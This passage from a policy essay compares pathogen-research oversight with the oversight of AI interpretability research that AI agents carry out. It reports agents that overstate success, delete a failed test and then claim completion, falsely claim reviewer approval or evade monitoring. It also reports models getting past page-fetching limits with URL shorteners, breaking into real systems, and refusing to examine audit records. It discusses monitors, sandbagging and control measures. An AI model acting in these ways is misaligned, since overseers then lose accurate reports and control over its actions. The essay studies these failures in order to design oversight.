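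Alpha compares the model only with itself, so a high value would not have shown that the model was right. A program that gave 5 to every paper mentioning flu and 0 to every other paper would have a perfect alpha but be useless to a biosecurity panel. Comparing different models is more informative. The keyword-selected papers averaged 1.16 with GPT-4.1 but only 0.19 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A funding agency could therefore change how much research needs review just by switching models.

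The keyword search may be an even bigger weakness, since a paper without the right words never reaches the language model. Biologists can at least search for the names of dangerous germs. A search for dangerous interpretability research might use words like "refusal" and "reward", and would miss a finding that a third of a model's attention heads do almost nothing.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

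Even accurate screening software can also produce mostly false alarms when concerning experiments are rare. Suppose agents run 10,000 experiments, of which ten are concerning. A screen with 90 per cent sensitivity flags nine of the ten. If it also has 99 per cent specificity, it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,990 harmless experiments, or about 100. The panel therefore receives about 109 alarms, of which nine are real.

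| Screen | Concerning experiments caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 9 of 10 | about 10 | 47% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 9 of 10 | about 100 | 8% |
| 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 8 of 10 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The last row resembles what current models achieve on one kind of misbehaviour. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) asked several models to find misbehaviour in human-labelled records of agents at work. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent records, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but don't seem good enough where nearly every case matters.

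False alarms are manageable if people can dismiss them quickly. At 20 minutes each, the 109 alarms in the middle row would take a reviewer about 36 hours, and at 1,000 experiments a day they would arrive over ten days, so one person could handle them. If alarms arriving at that rate each went through the 90-day procedure, almost a thousand cases would be pending at once. A panel that relied on automatic screening would therefore need a short first check before any full review.

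Missed cases are harder to deal with. One missed case every ten days is about 36 a year, and nobody would know which experiments they were. The figure of ten concerning experiments in 10,000 is also only an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured the actual rate in interpretability research.

A screen can also miss things because someone leaves them out of the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and staff noticed the omission only when they were gathering material for METR.

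Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Automatic screening can evidently handle this volume. The original mistake was in choosing which records to include, so a more accurate screen would not have corrected it.

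### Should AI systems review AI research?

At this scale, AI systems will have to do much of the reading. Anthropic already has Claude review proposed changes to its code, and expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. A retrospective test found that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so this is an improvement, but Claude would still have missed about two-thirds.

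METR found that AI reviewers had serious limits when it investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall and Thompson recount that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI systems to do most of the reading. It warned that these systems were often unreliable and that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. METR also said its methods would not have held up if the AI reviewers had been deceptive.

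AI reviewers might also favour work by models like themselves, even without any intention to deceive. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company. If such a bias exists, a model reviewing its own interpretability study might rate its own explanation of a feature above a person's correct one. Using another company's model would remove the most obvious conflict, though two models trained on much the same text may still make the same mistakes. It may also be inconvenient, since Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to examine the records in Hall and Thompson's test, at least with the original instructions.

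An AI reviewer would do the least harm if it could send cases to people but could not clear anything that the rules already mark for human review. People should also read a random sample of the cases it clears. To measure how much the reviewer misses, the panel could plant experiments it knows are concerning. If the reviewer caught 90 of 100, its true sensitivity would probably be between 83 and 94 per cent, at least for cases like the planted ones.

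AI companies already test their monitors by planting fake misbehaviour. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these cases but not how often the flagged cases reach a person, although later filters can discard them. A panel should measure what share of all planted cases reach a person, because a flagged case that is later discarded goes unreviewed, just as a missed one does.

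### Who signs when an agent changes its plan?

A biologist's signature on a negative attestation is credible because the biologist knows the plan and can lose funding for signing falsely. An AI agent may drop the plan after its third experiment, and the person who signed may not find out for days. The agent also has no grant to lose and can't go to prison, so signing the attestation itself would not give it the same reason to be careful.

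An AI agent's statements might also be false. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. In a public collection of sessions, a language-model judge found severe overstatement of success in 1.8 per cent and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9 per cent. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to update, then said it had finished updating the tests. Others falsely claimed to have approval from a reviewing agent.

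The rates were far lower in Transluce's own sessions, at 0.1 per cent for overstatement and zero for evasion, so they evidently depend on the tasks, the users or the models. Coding reports also differ from attestations. But if agents wrote 1,000 attestations a day at a rate of 1.8 per cent, the panel would receive 18 seriously misleading ones daily, written as confidently as the rest.

A named project leader should sign an attestation that stays true when the research plan changes. It would state that the agent has no permission to change weights, that it can reach only certain models, and that a monitor is running. Before exceeding these limits, the agent would have to stop and get a new signature. Its account of the proposed change would help the leader decide whether to sign, but wouldn't count as the attestation. The leader can't honestly promise that the agent will find nothing useful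 for building stronger models, so the attestation shouldn't include that claim.

Punishing the leader for overlooking one result among a thousand a day would be harsh, but the signature would be worthless if nobody ever faced a penalty. A reasonable rule would hold leaders responsible for maintaining the limits and acting on alarms, which they can do however fast the agents work.

### Can limits hold an agent?

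For the planning study, the panel might let the agent read and temporarily change the activations of two named models. It might forbid the agent from altering weights, using the internet, sending any signal to the team that trains models, or exceeding a fixed amount of computing power. Within these limits, the agent could run any number of experiments without waiting for further approval.

This is the most promising remedy, but it fails if agents find ways around the limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases where Claude did this. Some models accessed data that a website had restricted to people with an access token or a paid account. Others used URL shorteners, which give a web address a short alias, to get past limits in their page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour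 much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, most cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that can't finish its task as instructed works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The company thinks stating the permitted targets, actions and networks more clearly might have prevented some of these cases. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring.

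Clear instructions are worth having, but a panel should insist on technical barriers wherever possible. An agent told not to change a model's weights might change them anyway if that seemed the only way to finish its task. If it had read-only access to the weights file, it would first have to break the computer's security.

Someone also has to test the barriers. In the four break-ins, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An embedded assessor could have checked for a connection in a few minutes by trying to load a web page.

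**Automatic logs.** The computers that run the experiments should keep the records, because an agent's own summary may leave things out. A log can show with near certainty which models the agent opened, which code it ran and whether a file of weights changed. It shows much less about why the agent acted, and this may be getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the UK's AI Security Institute had anticipated. A panel should therefore write limits in terms of actions that a log can record, since "no training on internal signals" is easier to check than "no research intended to increase capabilities".

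US life-science policy allows random audits of up to a quarter of negative attestations, which in the earlier example would mean reading almost 250 a day. Smaller samples are likely to miss rare events. If one experiment in 1,000 is concerning, an auditor who reads 100 at random has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing one, and would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. Random audits are better for estimating how often the automatic screen is wrong and for giving managers a reason to keep honest records. To find violations, it would be more effective to audit projects that use powerful models or have recently changed their plans.

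The agent should not be the only judge of when to stop, because persistence is the fault that Anthropic observed. Separate software could halt the work if the agent tried to write to a file of weights or used too much computing power. The halt would have to be immediate, because the agent could run another thousand experiments in the 24 hours that life-science researchers have to report an unexpected danger.

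A condition based on capability is harder to set because test scores vary by chance. Suppose the software tests the model after each experiment and halts the agent if the score is more than two standard errors above the starting score. Chance alone will then cause about 23 halts in 1,000 experiments. Raising the limit to three standard errors cuts that to about one, but the software will then miss more small, real gains.

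Small gains matter because they can add up, and testing experiments one at a time will not show whether they do. The panel could ask the company to check every month whether the agents' combined findings would make a new model much cheaper or more capable. To answer with any confidence, the company would have to train a model using those findings together, which is the kind of research the ban restricts.

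## Where else does the comparison with pathogen research fail, and would other models fit better?

Rules designed for pathogens would fit research on model internals poorly even if AI agents worked no faster than people. Pathogen oversight relies on germs that people can lock up, laboratories that inspectors can find, harm that someone can trace to an experiment, grants that a funder can withhold, and bans that take little protection away from the public. Interpretability research has these features only in part or not at all. Other fields have also had to manage without some of them, so their methods might help.

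| What pathogen oversight relies on | Research on model internals | Oversight that might fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A physical agent that people can contain | The dangerous product is usually an idea, some code or a probe | Nuclear secrecy law, which controls information itself |
| Facilities that inspectors can find | Much of the work needs only a few chips | Verification of the kind used in arms control |
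| Harm traceable to one experiment | Many harmless results may add up | Expert review before publication, as in cryptography |
| Grants that a funder can withhold | Companies pay for their own work | Disclosure to government by agreement |
| Bans that cost little protection | A ban may remove a safeguard | Graded rules with exemptions, as for recombinant DNA |

### Findings are harder to contain than germs

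A dangerous virus is a physical thing. A laboratory can keep it behind airlocks, count the vials, and destroy them when the study ends.

The 2026 U.S. life-science policy depends on the difference between designing a germ and making one. The government does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design a new form of a germ, unless a country, institution or individual of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the germ itself. A team could therefore design a more transmissible flu virus on a computer without breaking the prohibition, but it could not get federal money to make the virus. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor research that combines AI and biology. Nextgov notes that this falls well short of banning the use of AI in hazardous projects.

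Drawing the line there makes some sense in biology. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the record of an April workshop that year, explains that computational work usually poses no risk on its own, because turning a design into a pathogen still takes specialised knowledge, resources and a laboratory.

Anyone who has a model's weights can try out a finding about its refusals the same afternoon, on the same kind of computer the researchers used and without any laboratory work. An exemption for purely computational research would cover the whole field of interpretability.

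The file that holds a model's weights is the closest equivalent to a vial of pathogen. A company can secure that file, which protects a closed model from outsiders who want to disable its refusals. But securing the weights does not contain a finding about how to build better models, because other developers can apply the finding to their own models.

Nuclear weapons law controls information directly. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, data about making or using atomic weapons are restricted from the moment someone creates them, unless the government releases them. This rule, known as "born secret", applies even to a physicist who works out part of a bomb design without government money or access to secret papers. Scher cites the 1954 version of the Act as a precedent for keeping AI research ideas from spreading.

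Nuclear secrecy was workable partly because officials could recognise most of what they wanted to hide, such as a method of separating isotopes. Anyone who learned the secret also needed uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get. Even so, secrecy was difficult to enforce against the press. In 1979 the US government won a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

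A born-secret rule for interpretability would be hard to write. If it covered everything about the internals of frontier models, it would classify a list of features for French grammar along with an auditor's evidence that a model was deceiving its users. Independent researchers who check on AI companies would then need the government's permission to read that evidence. The secrets would also be easy to leak because, as Scher notes, algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge.

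A narrow version might still be useful. A legislature could restrict, for example, methods for recovering a model's knowledge of biological weapons after developers have removed it. Officials could recognise such a method fairly easily, and few people outside the companies would need its details to oversee AI.

### Restricted research may be hard to find

High-containment laboratories are hard to hide because they need filtered air, special waste treatment and trained staff. In the US, anyone who holds a select agent must also register with the government.

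AI research can be much less visible than pathogen research. In Barnett's analysis, about half of the algorithmic innovations needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025 and fit in a single server. That is more computing capacity than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher considers it effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

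However, small experiments don't always show whether an idea works. Scher cites evidence that several of the most consequential innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales. A team that wants to improve frontier models will therefore eventually need more chips, which will make it easier to notice. Interpretability has another bottleneck, because studying the newest closed models requires their weights, which only a few companies have. Inspectors could find those companies much more easily than three people studying an open model on a rented server.

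Scher's 28 mechanisms, only some of which suit interpretability, fall into four groups: finding covert projects, monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, checking what known chips are doing, and keeping dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

For a company that openly studies its models' internals, automated code review looks the most useful. An AI system would scan the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only what is relevant to the rules. It might report that a script feeds a probe's output into a training score. Inspectors would learn about the violation without reading the company's other secrets. They would need proof that every required review took place, and confidence that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer and that it was not trying to sabotage the inspection.

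Resident auditors could help with that. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. METR's staff at Anthropic already hold a similar position, though no law requires it. However, AI inspectors would need a definition of restricted research as clear as the detailed rules nuclear inspectors enforce.

Another mechanism would detect the use of a discovery rather than the discovery itself. Suppose a team with eight unregistered chips studies a small model and finds a much cheaper design. The team would probably need a large cluster to build a powerful model with it. If the owners of large clusters had to submit their training code, reviewers could spot an undeclared method. The check would fail if the team had a large secret data centre, and Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

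Whistleblowers may be the best way to find violations. Scher's model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing depends on people knowing about the work. When AI agents do the research, fewer people need to know, and anyone with the right files can copy the agents to other machines. However, Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people as closely.

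Inspectors don't have to catch everyone, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut the effort put into frontier AI research to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If AI agents can do the work of many researchers, even 1 per cent of the former effort could achieve a lot.

### Many harmless results can add up

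A laboratory that produces a more dangerous flu virus usually knows which experiment did it. A reviewer can ask what one study might produce, and officials can penalise a team that fails to report the result. Tracing an outbreak back to a laboratory is much harder, as the dispute over COVID-19 shows, but the rules mostly deal with the experiment.

Gains in AI capability often have no single source. Suppose three interpretability findings each suggest a way to make training cheaper, and combining any two lets a developer build a much cheaper model. If any one of the findings had never appeared, the developer could have used the other two. Under the usual test of causation, which is whether the result would have happened anyway, none of the three caused the gain. If the developer had needed all three, each would count as a cause of the entire gain. A reviewer who sees only one of these projects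 can't tell which case applies.

Computational biologists face a similar difficulty, since the National Academies describe the risk from their field as "dynamic and often cumulative". Several people at the workshop wanted publication policies to account for what a new result makes possible when combined with existing knowledge. They also suggested "if-then" commitments, in which reviewers decide in advance what would make them tighten the rules. For example, an interpretability panel might commit to reviewing all work on probe-based rewards if anyone shows that such rewards improve a large model's performance on open-ended tasks.

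One of Scher's mechanisms would have outside testers measure the abilities of a company's new models and look for improvements that its declared computing power and methods could not explain. This could detect the combined effect of many small findings, although it would not identify which ones mattered. Nobody can yet predict very well how a given change in training will affect a model's abilities, so a surprising score would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

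Cryptographers have more practice than most researchers at judging a new result against what is already known. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, before publishing them. The arrangement was easy to get around. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish an encryption paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and Xerox agreed, but a reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

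A case from November 2026 went better. Anthropic had new results on lattice problems, the mathematics behind encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that the company first shared the results privately with several cryptographers. When Anthropic published the work, a new panel of specialists, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, released its assessment. The panel found that the proposed attack would need more computation than known attacks, so it threatened no standard in use.

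The process did not prevent a scare. *Nature* had already published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and when the panel's website appeared, people took its existence as a sign of catastrophe. Knodel still thinks the panel is the important part of the episode and wants more institutions like it.

The panel could give a clear answer because cryptographers have a shared measure of an attack's danger, the number of operations it needs compared with the best known attack. Interpretability reviewers could try something similar, such as estimating how much computing power a finding would save when combined with published methods. But cryptographers can often calculate the number of operations from a description of the attack, whereas the computing power saved by a finding about model internals depends on engineering that nobody has done yet.

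Voluntary review also misses whatever a company decides not to publish. Scher includes a compulsory version, with automated classifiers to speed it up, and cites the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the US government block the publication of patent applications that affect national security. Even compulsory review would cover only results that someone was trying to publish or patent.

### Oversight without grants

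The 2026 life-science policy is enforced mainly through funding, which leaves gaps even in biology. In a footnote, the U.S. government accepts that it would need further legislation to stop all DGOF research in the country. It leaves a working group of agencies to explore rules for privately funded projects.

An AI company that pays for interpretability research out of its own revenue has no grant to lose. It may have government contracts, but it might decide to give them up if it earns most of its money from other customers.

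Coordinated disclosure doesn't depend on grants. In software security, someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can repair it, gives them time to do so, and only then publishes the details. The US government and several AI companies tried a version of this in 2026, after AI systems found weaknesses in encryption.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, all three had paused such research, Anthropic since October and Google in November.

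According to *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), three US government bodies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, in which the companies said they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, reported them promptly to the government, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also began strengthening their models' safeguards to prevent the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

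Anthropic had been much more open about less dangerous results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack on HAWK, a new digital-signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. Over five months, the company published one set of results openly, had specialists examine a second before publication, and kept a third secret in consultation with the government, although no grant rule required any of these steps.

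But secrecy also caused problems. The government and the companies named no algorithms, and *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that filled with rumours that the encryption protecting banks was about to fail. Bitcoin lost much of its value. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a critical account by an independent security expert, warns that panic could push organisations into rushed, expensive upgrades that take down important systems.

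The secret may not have been very secure either. The NSA published advice on which kinds of encryption to replace. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from it that the hidden discovery might be an attack on a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. Defenders need such advice to know what to replace, but attackers can use it to work out where to look.

People who have followed the case disagree about the pause. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to take these decisions, and VandeHei calls its handling "smart, proactive thinking", although he likens the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Similarly, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age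 of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing makes encryption stronger. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause had used up about two-thirds of that lead.

Withholding the methods was easier to justify than stopping the research. Organisations can move to the newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, without knowing how the attack works. But a general pause also stops researchers from looking for flaws in the new standards, which everyone is about to depend on.

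Disclosure to government would work for an interpretability finding if somebody could fix the problem it revealed. Suppose a company learns how a model can behave well only while a particular monitor is running. The company could privately warn everyone who uses that monitor, and they could switch to another before the details came out. A developer can also strengthen a closed model's refusals after learning how they can be disabled. If the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, so disclosure gives only a warning.

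A capability gain can't be repaired the way a security flaw can. If the company told other developers, the gain would spread. If it told only the government, officials would know more, but the company could still use its discovery. The government might also want the discovery for itself, just as the NSA has its own reasons to value a way of breaking codes. Soghoian thinks the official US process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws is already biased.

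Voluntary disclosure may become mandatory. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering security clearances for AI industry researchers who do sensitive cryptography, and arrangements for the agency to see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source feared that foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work once the government classified it, which would bring the system close to the born-secret rule. AI companies employ many foreign experts, so a similar rule for interpretability could exclude some of the people best able to find dangerous behaviour in models.

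### A ban can remove protection

If officials stop a dangerous flu experiment, hospitals still have vaccines, masks and ventilation. The suspended tuberculosis projects show that such bans do cause harm, but mostly later, when treatments arrive late or never. A ban on interpretability work, by contrast, could take away a safeguard that overseers already use, or stop them from repairing one that is beginning to fail.

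Suppose a monitor catches 60 per cent of an AI agent's attempts to exceed its limits, and a proposed study of the model's activations would raise that to 80 per cent. Over 50 attempts, the monitor would miss ten more if reviewers refused the study. They should count those ten misses as a harm of refusal, just as they would count faster AI progress as a harm of approval. If Hobbhahn is right that overseers can usually use interpretability findings sooner than developers, refusal will often do more harm than approval.

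Reviewers would make fewer serious mistakes if they had options besides prohibiting a project or sending it for a long review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had such options since 1976, when it issued guidelines for research with recombinant DNA. Most experiments that put DNA into a standard, harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* are exempt. For some others, researchers only have to notify the Institutional Biosafety Committee when they start. Riskier experiments need the committee's approval first, and a few also need approval from NIH, such as giving a germ resistance to a drug that doctors need, if the germ would not naturally acquire that resistance.

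NIH now plans to replace these rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains the draft released in August, which was open for comments until 19 October. It would extend oversight from genetically modified material to all biomedical laboratory work with biohazards, including natural germs, while "removing red tape for low-risk research". A comparison by NIH (2026) describes three changes that could be useful elsewhere:

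- A single committee member, or a small group of members, could approve certain low-risk types of experiment on behalf of the whole committee. The current rules don't allow this.
- NIH would decide the first request to use lighter containment for a germ in the two most dangerous of its four risk groups. Local committees could then decide later requests for germs that NIH had already approved for lighter containment. At present every such request goes to NIH.
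- Institutions would deal with minor accidents themselves and report serious ones to NIH, but would have to post all the reports on a public website.

Interpretability reviewers could copy the first two changes almost directly. One qualified person could approve a study that traces a model's error to its cause, since the full committee would add little. Once a national panel had set conditions for safely training a copy of a model to deceive people, company committees could apply them to later projects.

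The exemptions would be harder to copy. The *E. coli* exemption is safe partly because the laboratory strain survives poorly outside the laboratory, so modified bacteria are unlikely to spread. But a discovery made in a weak AI model can be used to improve a strong one, so an exemption for interpretability research should depend on what researchers do and not only on which model they study.

NIH also relaxed its DNA rules within a few years, as scientists learned that most of the experiments were less dangerous than feared. Rules for interpretability could instead need to become stricter, because the tools become more useful to developers as they improve. Exemptions that were reasonable at first might have to end within a year.

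The NIH model would still depend on funding. The NIH draft covers all biohazard research at any institution that receives NIH funding, whoever pays for the particular project, but it does not bind a company that receives none. Similar rules could bind an AI company only if a legislature gave them the force of law.

### Which procedures are still useful?

Supporters of the life-science model could accept all these differences and reply that an inexact comparison can still be useful, because reviewers can borrow a procedure from biology even if ideas don't behave like viruses.

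The best candidate is probably the risk mitigation plan, which requires a team to prepare for dangerous results before the work starts. An interpretability team could decide in advance who would receive any method it found for disabling refusals. The advisers on the bird flu papers had to decide this after the results existed.

The duty to stop and report an unexpected danger is useful too, as long as software can halt an agent without waiting for a person. The rule that nobody may review a project in which they have a conflict of interest is also useful. NIH's proposal to publish incident reports would suit cases where an agent exceeds its permissions, since other laboratories could check whether their own agents had done the same.

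Critics can rightly answer that these procedures are not special to pathogen research. Scher, for example, takes the idea of registering research plans from clinical trials and research on human subjects. A government could therefore adopt such procedures without calling interpretability dual-use research of concern (DURC). The life sciences still offer an unusually detailed record of what goes wrong when reviewers judge knowledge that could be misused. Experts have disagreed about finished papers, and a vague definition halted tuberculosis research.

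The timetable for reviewing pathogen policy should not carry over, because AI changes too quickly. The U.S. government promises to review its pathogen policy at least every four years. On that schedule, a policy written when ChatGPT was released in late 2022 might not be reviewed until late 2026.
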